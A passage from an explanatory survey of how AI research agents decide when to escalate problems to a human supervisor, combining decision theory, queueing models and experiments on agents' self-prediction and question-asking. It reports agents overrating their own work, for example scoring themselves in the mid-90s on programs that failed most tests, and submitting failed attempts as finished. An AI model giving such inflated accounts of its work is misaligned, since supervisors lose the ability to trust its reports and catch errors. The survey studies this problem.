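Poor discrimination also causes needless escalations. Agent A from the earlier example gives every task a 50% chance of success once the supervisor has corrected its bias, so at a cost ratio of 4 it escalates all ten. Agent B escalates only the five it would have failed, at half the cost.

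In research, the harm an error does is perhaps the hardest number to estimate. A false lemma does little harm if a colleague finds it the next day, but a great deal if three later papers rest on it. When an error is much worse than a needless escalation, the agent also needs a very precise estimate of its chance of being right. If it should escalate whenever that chance is below 98%, it has to distinguish problems it solves 97% of the time from those it solves 99% of the time, which would take hundreds of past results on similar problems.

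### The reject option and learning to defer

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates the rule in general form, which is to reject when the expected loss from answering is at least c, the cost of rejecting. If an error has a loss of 1, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − c, which is DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold.

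Chow also showed how to calculate the system's error rate from how often it rejects. Suppose again that the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the threshold is 75%. The system answers a quarter of the inputs, with an average confidence of 87.5%, so 12.5% of those answers are wrong, or about 3% of all inputs. This calculation doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a research supervisor could use it to count missed escalations without hiring referees. But it works only if the stated probabilities are correct. If the agent is overconfident, the calculated error rate will be too low.

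Errors in the probabilities also undermine the rule itself. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is inappropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, which language models always do. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of input, which did better at classifying remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds could also help with GPT-5-mini, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found to be biased in opposite directions on loans and comment moderation. A research supervisor could use one threshold for literature searches and another for proofs, if she had enough past results of each kind.

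Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection and doesn't account for who handles the rejected input. Machine learning research on *learning to defer* adds the expert who takes over. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if only accuracy matters, the model should defer when its chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. If asking the expert also carries a penalty, the model should defer only when the expert's advantage is large enough to justify it.

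In most earlier methods, developers first trained the model to be as accurate as possible and then decided when it should defer. Mozannar and Sontag argue for training the model and its deferral rule together, and give an example with two groups of cases. The expert is perfect on the larger group, and the model is too simple to do well on both. If the model is trained alone, it compromises between the groups and does badly on each. Training it with a deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one properly. This suggests that a research agent's skill is most valuable on problems where its supervisor is weak or slow, even if developing that skill makes the agent worse at things she does easily.

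*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the decision to cover what information an expert should get as well as which expert should take the case. The system incurs a penalty for each. An agent faces a similar choice between sending its supervisor a one-page summary and sending the full log of everything it tried, which affects how long the referral takes her.

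### Escalating in mid-task

All these rules treat escalation as one decision per problem, but a research agent may work for hours, and it learns more about its chances of solving the problem as it works. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh models escalation as an *optimal stopping* problem, in which an agent decides at each step whether to hand the problem over now or continue and decide again later.

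A junior model works on a task for up to T steps. After each step it updates b, its estimated chance that the finished answer will be correct. Shaikh bases this estimate on the model's output, for example how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next words. Because a model can be confidently wrong, developers have to learn how this raw uncertainty relates to b from past attempts with known outcomes.

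Each further step costs κ, an escalation costs γ, and a wrong final answer costs L. The supervisor, who in Shaikh's case is a stronger model, gives a correct answer with probability q. At the last step, keeping the problem costs (1 − b)L on average and escalating it costs γ + (1 − q)L. So the agent should escalate when

b < q − γ/L

With a supervisor who is always right, q is 1 and this becomes the threshold of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju.

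An agent that escalates before the last step also saves the resources that the remaining steps would use, but it gives up the chance that another step might bring evidence that makes the escalation unnecessary.

Waiting for more evidence before deciding whether to escalate can reduce the expected loss. Let L = 1, γ = 0.15 and q = 0.9, so escalating has an expected loss of 0.25. Suppose the agent has one step left and estimates its chance of success at 60%, so keeping the problem has an expected loss of 0.4. The last step adds 0.002 to the loss and will show that the chance is either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. At 90% the agent keeps the problem, with an expected loss of 0.1, and at 30% it escalates, with an expected loss of 0.25. Including the step, the average is 0.177, so waiting is better than escalating now. Waiting helps because the agent can act differently in the two cases,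 even though its estimated chance of success is still 60% on average.

Shaikh proves that the best policy has a threshold at every step, assuming that each new piece of evidence is independent of the earlier ones once we know whether the agent will succeed. In a simulation of 40-step tasks with the costs above, the threshold stays between 2% and 8% until the last step and then jumps to 75%, so the agent escalates early only when it is very unlikely to succeed. A simpler rule, which compares escalating now with finishing the task and ignores the value of new evidence, escalated 62% of tasks at the first step. It was less accurate than the best policy (93.4% against 96.0%) and had higher computing costs.

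When Shaikh raised the cost per step tenfold, the pattern reversed, and the best policy was to escalate almost everything during the first 20 steps. This suggests that a research agent should wait before escalating when computing is cheap and its supervisor's time is expensive, but only while it is still learning about its chances of success. An agent that has tried the same failing approach for six hours learns little from a seventh, so it has no reason to wait.

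### What misjudgment costs the stopping rule

Shaikh also limits how much an agent can lose by misjudging its chances. *Regret* here is the extra cost compared with an agent that draws the right conclusions from the same evidence. When the threshold is the chance of success at which finishing the task and escalating it cost the same,

regret ≤ L × average distance between the estimated and the correct chance

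The bound holds because a misjudgment changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the estimate and the correct value. The loss is then L times the distance from the correct value to the threshold, which is less than the distance from the correct value to the estimate. In the earlier example, where the agent estimated 80%, the true chance was 60% and an error was as bad as 4 escalations, the bound is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and the actual loss is 0.6.

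Shaikh first claimed that this bound holds for any threshold, then withdrew the claim. If the threshold is wrongly set at 50%, with the costs above, an agent that estimates its chance of success at 51% when the true chance is 49% keeps a problem it should escalate. Its estimate is off by only two points, but the mistake costs 0.26.

Shaikh concludes from the bound that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. "Calibration" here means closeness to the best estimate the evidence allows, which requires more than a low ECE. Agent A, with an estimate of 50% on all ten tasks, has an ECE of zero, but its regret is large if it had evidence that could distinguish the tasks. Shaikh therefore recommends the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), where lower is better. Agent B scores about 0.19 without any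 correction, which is better than Agent A's 0.25 after correction, even though Agent B's ECE is much worse.

Even so, the bound doesn't measure how good the evidence is. If agent A's evidence is the same for every task, 50% is the best estimate anyone could make from it. The regret is then zero, but the supervisor still has to take all ten tasks.

Confidently wrong attempts are the worst case for any such rule. Shaikh simulated them by giving some failing tasks the same signals as successful ones. When this affected 30% of the failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A supervisor might well have taken the drop in questions for progress, even though the work had got worse.

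### When the supervisor may not know either

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as the one the human prefers, so the supervisor is always right. That is reasonable for film recommendations. The First Proof mathematicians were in a similar position because they had already solved the problems they set. Someone who directs agents on open problems doesn't already know the answers, and Shaikh's q shows what difference that makes.

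If an escalation is a quarter as bad as an error, the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below q − 0.25, where q is the supervisor's chance of being right. This threshold falls from 75% with a perfect supervisor to 25% with one who is right half the time. At q = 25% it reaches zero, and the agent should never escalate, even when it is almost sure to fail. Taken literally, this would mean that agents at the frontier of research, where supervisors may be right that rarely, should return everything as finished.

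That conclusion assumes that Shaikh's supervisor always returns an answer and that her wrong answers do as much damage as the agent's. Those assumptions suit a cascade of two models better than they suit research. A mathematician who can't do a proof usually knows it and leaves the problem open, which does much less harm than a false theorem.

Suppose, as another illustration, that the supervisor always recognizes when she has failed, and that leaving the problem open costs u. Escalating then costs γ + (1 − q)u, and the agent should escalate when

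b < 1 − γ/L − (1 − q)u/L

The table assumes that an escalation and an open problem each cost a quarter as much as a wrong result.

| Supervisor's chance of solving the problem (q) | Threshold if her failures pass for answers | Threshold if she recognizes her failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 65% | 73% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 25% | never escalate | 56% |
| 0% | never escalate | 50% |

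If the supervisor knows her own limits, a low chance that she can solve the problem (q) only moderately lowers the threshold below which the agent should escalate. Even if she has no chance of solving it, the agent should still escalate when its own chance is below 50%, because this keeps a probable error out of the finished work. Her ability to recognize her own failures matters more here than her ability to solve the problem. If the supervisor is another language model, it may recognize its own failures no better than the agent does.

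Shaikh's model also uses the same q for every problem. But in a small coding test that Shaikh ran, the senior model solved 81% of all tasks and only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the junior had failed. A supervisor who estimated q from her overall record would expect too much from escalations of the hardest problems.

### The supervisor's queue

So far an escalation has had a fixed cost, but it costs more when the supervisor is busy because other cases in the queue have to wait longer. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticize work on learning to defer for ignoring this. In their model, the cost of an escalation is a fixed fee plus a "shadow price", the extra delay that one more case causes for the system. They prove that the shadow price never falls as the backlog grows, so under the best policy, a busy system keeps some cases that it would have sent to a person on a quieter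 day.

The waiting times can be considerable. A span of 50 in the first illustration assumes that the supervisor is busy every minute, which is unrealistic if problems arrive at random. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies standard queueing theory to human oversight and notes that the expected wait grows without limit as the operators approach full load. If each referral takes six minutes on average, a supervisor with 40 agents is busy 80% of the time, and a referral waits about 24 minutes before she gets to it. With 45 agents the wait is 54 minutes, and with 49 it is nearly five hours. (These figures use the simplest queueing model, with one supervisor and random arrivals and service times.)

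*SARC* adds that an escalation is useless if the answer comes after the agent's action has become irreversible, and requires the agent to treat the action as forbidden when nobody can respond in time. Most research steps are easy to undo, so waiting mainly delays the work. Exceptions include using up a rare sample and submitting a paper.

Wang and Rachev prove that if the cases a safety standard reserves for people arrive faster than people can handle them, no escalation policy can both meet the standard and keep the queue from growing forever. In the illustration, 60 agents with perfect judgment, each taking an hour per problem, together escalate 12 problems an hour, but the supervisor can handle only 10. She can direct fewer agents, find a colleague to help, or let the agents keep problems they can't solve.

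Needless escalations can therefore cause missed ones. They fill the queue, so every other escalation takes longer to resolve and fewer problems are worth escalating. They also leave less time for checking. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer of AI drafts and finds that as congestion makes her time more valuable, she lets more drafts of intermediate risk through unread. If risky drafts become more common as the workload rises, she becomes less careful when more of the drafts need careful reading.

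## Experiments on whether agents can predict their own success

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked language models how likely they were to know the answer to a question and found that the models could predict which questions they would get right. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the result more cautiously, saying that larger models can give a useful signal when researchers ask in the right format.

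Fixing a bug takes a series of file edits, commands and test runs, so Kaddour and colleagues ask agents for the probability that the whole series will succeed. This is harder to predict than whether an agent can recall a fact, because one bad edit can ruin an attempt at a task the agent mostly understands. In most of the models that researchers have tested, the estimates improve little or get worse as the agent works, even though error messages and failed tests should help it judge its chances.

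### Predictions before the work starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They began with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. They showed each model every task, told it not to solve the task yet, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They warned in the prompt that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". Separately, they had each model attempt every task.

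Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but showed no trend among the GPT or Llama models. Most models did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. This ability, measured by AUROC, also rose with general ability only in the Claude family. Part of that rise may be Claude models catching up, since most of them had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

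The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning for this test, because a model that can reason before it replies could solve a short task first and then "predict" the result. The test therefore covers only quick predictions about short tasks, while a research agent would normally have time to consider whether a problem is too hard for it.

### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could see its earlier offers, decisions and outcomes throughout.

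Each task had a 50% chance of coming from a pool of 271 that the models had solved, and otherwise came from a pool of 193 that they had failed. Each model went through all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine offers. A model that accepts every offer, or declines every offer, breaks even on average. A model that predicted its success perfectly would accept half the offers and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

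The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most from their failures and earned much more on the ninth offer than on the first. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions, and its profit stayed near zero. No Llama model improved notably. More capable models generally learned better, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. All the models stayed overconfident, even though the instructions told them to treat each failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. They could solve only half of the tasks but predicted an average success rate above 50%.

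The profits rose mainly because the models accepted fewer offers. AUROC rose only slightly for most models and fell for several of the smaller ones. Profit can grow even if a model gets no better at telling which tasks it can solve. Suppose a model estimates 95% for the tasks it can solve and 85% for those it can't, and accepts any offer above 80%. It takes every contract and earns nothing. If a few failures lead it to raise its threshold to 90%, it earns the full 50 cents per offer with the same estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 behaved similarly, though less perfectly. By the fifth offer it accepted about half the contracts, while its average prediction had fallen only modestly.

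Some agents can partly correct for their own overconfidence if they learn which of their attempts failed. The contractor learned this right after each submission. A research agent whose proof contains a subtle error may not learn of it for weeks, if ever. The pools also left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others did not, probably the ones where a model's chances are hardest to judge.

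Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models' choices made sense given their stated estimates. With $1 to win and $1 to lose, someone indifferent to risk should accept whenever the chance of success is above 50%, but every model was more cautious. Almost all their decisions were consistent with a threshold, which could depend on how much money the model had made so far. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' estimates, and were bad because those estimates were inflated.

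"Rational" is a fairly weak condition here. The researchers worked out how much each model must value money for its thresholds to make sense, and checked that it always valued more money above less. But any threshold p between 0 and 100% passes this check. If u(w) is the value of having w dollars, then at the threshold

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

and if one of the bracketed differences is positive, so is the other. A model that demanded a 99% chance before accepting a one-dollar bet would also count as rational. Each model also wrote its estimate and its decision in the same short reply, which makes it easier for the two to agree. What the experiment does support is that these models acted on their stated confidence, so their losses came mostly from bad estimates and not from ignoring good ones.

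### Estimates during and after the work

For longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues ran five OpenAI models and five Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in an existing software project. Agents could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

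All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the final estimate distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the estimate after the first tool call. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

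The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence initially grew faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, which made the two easier to tell apart, but their confidence on the failed tasks later caught up. A supervisor would therefore have learned more from these models' estimates early in the task than from those shortly before the end. Several Sonnet models' AUROC rose again when the researchers asked them to judge the work they had submitted.

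Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where changes average 107 lines across about four files. The estimates of success came from a separate session of the same model, not from the agent that did the work. That session had either read the project's code before any attempt or seen the finished change.

| | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before (95% interval) | AUROC after (95% interval) |
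|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

The models predicted success 2 to 4.5 times as often as it occurred. All three had a slightly higher AUROC when predicting before the work than after it, which is surprising because a finished change should contain more information than a description of the problem. The differences are not statistically significant, and with 100 tasks per model the intervals are too wide to tell which predictions were better. But it is reasonably clear that seeing the solution didn't help much.

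Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before any attempt, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need the exact name of an internal setting and couldn't look it up. After seeing the code, the model raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the change failed.

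The researchers also had the separate session review the work when the agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. In these reviews, the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%, and the estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex dropped from 67% to 47%. But confidence fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for attempts that failed. With Claude it fell slightly more for the successes (46 points against 38), so a supervisor who stepped in where confidence fell most would have done slightly worse than one who picked at random. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

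Confidence rose during the work in the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested and fell in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The experiments used different tasks and models, and one had the agent estimate its own success while the other used an observer instructed to look for signs of confusion. A trend in confidence seems to depend heavily on who is asked and how, which makes it a poor signal for escalation.

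An AUROC of about 0.6 is better than chance, but it helps a supervisor only a little. If the estimates for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the failures at an AUROC of 0.62 also escalates 66% of the successes. In the earlier illustration, where agents can solve 80% of their problems, the supervisor could then direct about 15 agents, roughly as many as if she checked every result herself. She would also still receive wrong results for 4% of all problems without knowing it.

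### Why the estimates are too high

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has committed to instead of criticizing it. This may contribute to overconfidence, but it does not easily explain Kaddour and colleagues' results. Their estimators had not done the work themselves, and they were far too optimistic even when there was no work yet to assess.

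In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own, so models don't always favor their own work. Both models were overconfident about both sets of changes. Asking several models doesn't solve the overconfidence. Before the work started, all three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduces the overconfidence somewhat.

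Because the estimator was a separate session, Kaddour and colleagues did not test whether the working agent knows something about its chances of success that an observer can't see. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) cites conflicting evidence on this. In one study, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did, including more capable ones. In another, most models predicted their own word probabilities no better than an identical model could. If an agent has no such private knowledge, a supervisor loses little by asking a fresh copy for the estimate instead.

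### Comparison with people

Barkan and colleagues did not collect human predictions for their coding tasks because it would have been far too expensive. They instead cite Cash and colleagues (2025), who asked people and language models about trivia and hand-drawn pictures. The models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better, and their AUROC values were similar to those in the coding experiments. Barkan and colleagues also cite Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), who used multiple-choice questions and found that task difficulty affects models' calibration less than people's. In both studies, many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

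These comparisons make the models look less strange, but they hold them to a low standard. Barkan and colleagues note that most people are poorly calibrated, though a small minority are quite well calibrated. A mathematician who has spent years on one kind of problem might well be in that minority when she makes predictions in her own field, but none of these studies tested such a person on her own work.

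Agents seem to misjudge time differently from people, who often expect to finish sooner than they do. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that agents mostly expect to take longer than they do. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and both guessed about an hour and a half for most of them. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its guesses looked quite good, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes. Neither model could tell long jobs from short ones very well. When one program took Opus ten times as long as another, Opus had typically forecast that it would take only about 1.7 times as long.

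### Whether more capable models predict better

The models in these results may be out of date, and there is some evidence that better models predict their own success more accurately. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* cites work from 2023 in which larger models were better calibrated and better at predicting their errors. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares Brier scores, where lower is better, and finds that the larger model beat the smaller one in every family and generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, while the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. But newer models did not always do better, as Flash-Lite also did worse than the previous generation of Gemini models.

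Some of this improvement has little to do with self-knowledge. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that median confidence stayed between 80% and 100% across model sizes. The larger models were better calibrated because they got more answers right, which brought their accuracy closer to their stated confidence. As with agent A in the earlier example, better calibration of this kind doesn't help a supervisor decide which tasks to take over.

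Brier scores have the same weakness. A model that is right 95% of the time and always says 95% scores 0.05, and one that is right half the time and always says 50% scores 0.25, but neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Measures of ranking are more informative and give less reason for optimism. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, AUROC had no upward trend outside the Claude family. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested four open-weight models and one frontier model on three sets of questions, and found that a ranking measure of confidence did not depend on model size or subject difficulty.

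Results on how models handle impossible questions and tasks are also mixed. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) finds no relation across 12 models between capability and declining unanswerable questions. Two models never declined one, while a smaller model from one of the same developers always did. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gives agents a point for stopping on an infeasible task or completing a feasible one. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 61%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the largest model scored 58% and the smallest 47%, but a model with 27 billion parameters beat one with 122 billion. Larger models are also better at completing the feasible tasks, so the rise in scores with size overstates any gain in self-knowledge.

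In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared a strong open-weight model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on an easier and a harder benchmark of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a terminal. Each model first estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then attempted every task 32 times.

| | Actual success, easier tasks | Overconfidence | Actual success, harder tasks | Overconfidence |
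|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The stronger model was clearly less overconfident. All three models predicted lower success rates on the harder tasks, and their predictions fell by almost as much as their actual success rates. The predictions for individual tasks were less accurate. On one task involving authentication over a network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

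The Brier scores support the same conclusion. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier benchmark, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have scored by answering 73% every time. Removing its average overconfidence would improve its score by only about 0.02, leaving it barely ahead of that constant guess. The same correction would leave the two small models at or slightly behind the scores of their own constant guesses. The estimates might still rank tasks better than this suggests if they are just too extreme, but as probabilities they contain very little information about which tasks a model will fail.

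GLM-5.2 had a larger advantage over the small models at recognizing success after an attempt than at predicting it beforehand. Suvarna and colleagues had each model read the logs of 32 attempts and pick the best one. When the models chose among their own attempts on the easier tasks, GLM-5.2 achieved 74% of the possible improvement over a random pick, while the two small models achieved 23% and 28%. On the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 achieved 52%, and the small models achieved 44% and 41%. Greater capability may therefore help an agent check its work more than it helps the agent foresee failure, though the advantage shrinks on harder tasks.

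### The newest models

Most of the models tested by Barkan and colleagues and by Kaddour and colleagues have since been replaced, and there is less evidence on their successors. In their study of agents rebuilding programs, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents to score their own work from 0 to 100, and compared those scores with results on hidden tests. The scores measure how much of the job an agent thinks it got right, which is not quite the same as its chance of success.

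Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, and their self-scores had little relation to how well each program did. In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol was still overconfident and gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several programs that passed fewer than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 for two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

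Opus 5's more modest estimates look like a real change, and a supervisor would probably prefer them. But Opus 5 scored an average of 96.8% on these programs, so an agent that habitually guessed 85% would also have looked underconfident. Its estimates for the programs it failed on are a better test, but there were few of those. On the source code of PHP, a programming language, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 scored 7% and 14.5%, and both had guessed about 70%. Those guesses were far too high, though Opus 5's was low enough that a supervisor who checked everything rated below 80% would have seen the problem. This is only one program, so the evidence is limited.

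*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, finds that GPT-5.6 Sol placed nearly all its answers in the top confidence band. Its average stated confidence in that band was 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. In a condition with buried evidence, it gave only five answers a confidence below 90%, and four of those were wrong. Low confidence was therefore a useful warning, but another 22 wrong answers in that condition had a confidence of 90% or more. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely over the confidence scale.

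In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), four models rated their confidence after attempting tasks on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps. Their ratings had an average AUROC of 0.72, and a method that looks up similar past attempts raised this to 0.86. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, catching 80% of the failures would mean escalating 51% of the successes at an AUROC of 0.72 and 25% at 0.86, compared with 66% earlier. The researchers regard AppWorld as a hard case for self-assessment because failed attempts show no obvious signs of failure. These results suggest that Kaddour and colleagues' values near 0.5 are not typical of every kind of task.

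### Harder tasks and unreliable success

People also tend to give better models harder work. An agent that can do last year's tasks with 95% reliability has little need to recognize its limits on them, so its users move on to tasks that it fails more often. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on engineering tasks that experts wrote for unfamiliar software projects. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 27% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23%, and no other model got above 9%. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested on hard tasks had similarly low success rates. If confidence falls more slowly than success as tasks get harder, as it did by a small margin for all three models in the study by Suvarna and colleagues, each move to harder tasks brings back some of the overconfidence that better performance had removed.

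Partial success makes this worse. Most runs by the two leading models earned at least 40% of the credit, so a typical failure contains a lot of correct work. An agent, or a supervisor who glances at the result, could easily mistake it for a finished job.

Many of these tasks were also at the edge of the agents' competence, where they succeeded in some runs but not others. Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, but in all five on only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. Even if Opus 5.5 knew exactly how hard each task was for it, it could not tell from that alone whether the attempt it had just finished had earned full credit on the 38 tasks where its results varied.

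After training, the small agents in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) could recognize from the first step which tasks they would fail, but had much more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. An ordinary AUROC mixes these two abilities, since an agent can score well just by knowing which tasks are hard. This may partly explain why estimates made before the work are often as good as those made after it. Both abilities matter for escalation. An agent that knows a problem is hard can hand it over before working on it for hours, but it must judge the particular attempt to avoid returning a false proof of a theorem that it might have proved correctly on another try.

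## Experiments on when agents choose to ask or hand over

In most of the experiments on self-prediction, researchers asked the agents how likely they were to succeed. Nobody asks during ordinary work, so an agent has to notice for itself that its chances are poor, decide that they are poor enough to justify taking up the supervisor's time, and then hand the problem over instead of submitting what it has. An agent that correctly puts its chances at 30% can still submit its work as finished. To find out what agents do when they doubt they will succeed, researchers have given them a way to ask for help or hand over the problem, and recorded when they use it.

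### Asking about missing information

Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI published the HiL-Bench test in April 2026. It has 300 tasks, half coding and half database queries, which contain 1,131 planted gaps, or *blockers*, about four per task. In 42% of the blockers a necessary value is missing, in 36% the request has several reasonable readings, and in 22% two instructions contradict each other, as in a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

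The annotators had to plant gaps that no agent could fill by guessing or searching. For example, they could not leave out the number of retries after an error, because an experienced engineer would guess three. Trinh and colleagues then kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking. They also told the agents that a knowledgeable human was available and that they should ask about anything they couldn't resolve. So these agents had permission to stop, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not have in First Proof.

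The pass rates below count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| | Pass rate with full information | Pass rate when it must decide to ask | Recall (gaps asked about) | Precision (questions about a real gap) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 1.7 |
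| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 4.7 |

Every model did far worse when it had to decide for itself what to ask. Ask-F1, which combines recall and precision, ranged from 19% to 62%. GPT-5.3-Codex gained almost nothing from being able to ask. Its pass rates were 5% and 3%, no better than the 5% ceiling the researchers had set for models that couldn't ask.

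The pass rates understate the agents' judgment, because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to solve it. If an agent has a 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps, and these chances are independent, it asks about all four only 13% of the time. Over three attempts, it would ask about all four at least once 34% of the time, which happens to be Gemini's pass rate on the database tasks. Recall is a fairer measure of judgment, but recall was also poor, especially in coding, where every model missed more than 60% of the gaps.

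Trinh and colleagues suggest that coding conventions offer a plausible default for almost anything, so the agents picked one and continued. Agents can more easily recognize when they lack the private definitions in a company's database. Research may be more like coding, because most fields have customary choices that an agent could adopt without asking.

Agents find most of the gaps only while doing the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the database questions and could ask the human but had no access to the database, its recall fell from 63% to 11%. A supervisor who invites questions only at the start would therefore miss most of what her agents need to ask. In the self-prediction results, by contrast, doing the work often did little to improve an agent's estimate of its chances. An agent can come across an undefined column as it works, but it may see no sign of a subtle error in its own reasoning.

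The simulated human is stricter than most colleagues would be. It is a language model that returns the missing information only if a question targets a specific gap, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". One question can resolve at most one gap, even if it covers two. These rules keep the scoring consistent, but they probably understate the value of broad questions, which a helpful person would often answer. Even so, Claude's questions on coding tasks would annoy a supervisor, since about 3.4 of the 4.7 it asked per task were irrelevant by this standard.

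Newer models do much better. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best pass rate over both kinds of task, at 28%. By October, the Scale Labs rankings listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 67% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. If these are pass rates like the earlier ones, and we again assume independence, the leading model must ask about roughly 80% of the gaps. Some of the gain could be specific to this kind of test, because two thirds of the tasks are public and Trinh and colleagues showed that training on such tasks raises the scores. But the claim that frontier agents can't tell when to ask for missing information is out of date.

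Even a perfect score would show only that an agent notices missing information, and not that it knows which proofs it can do.

### Failing to notice and failing to act

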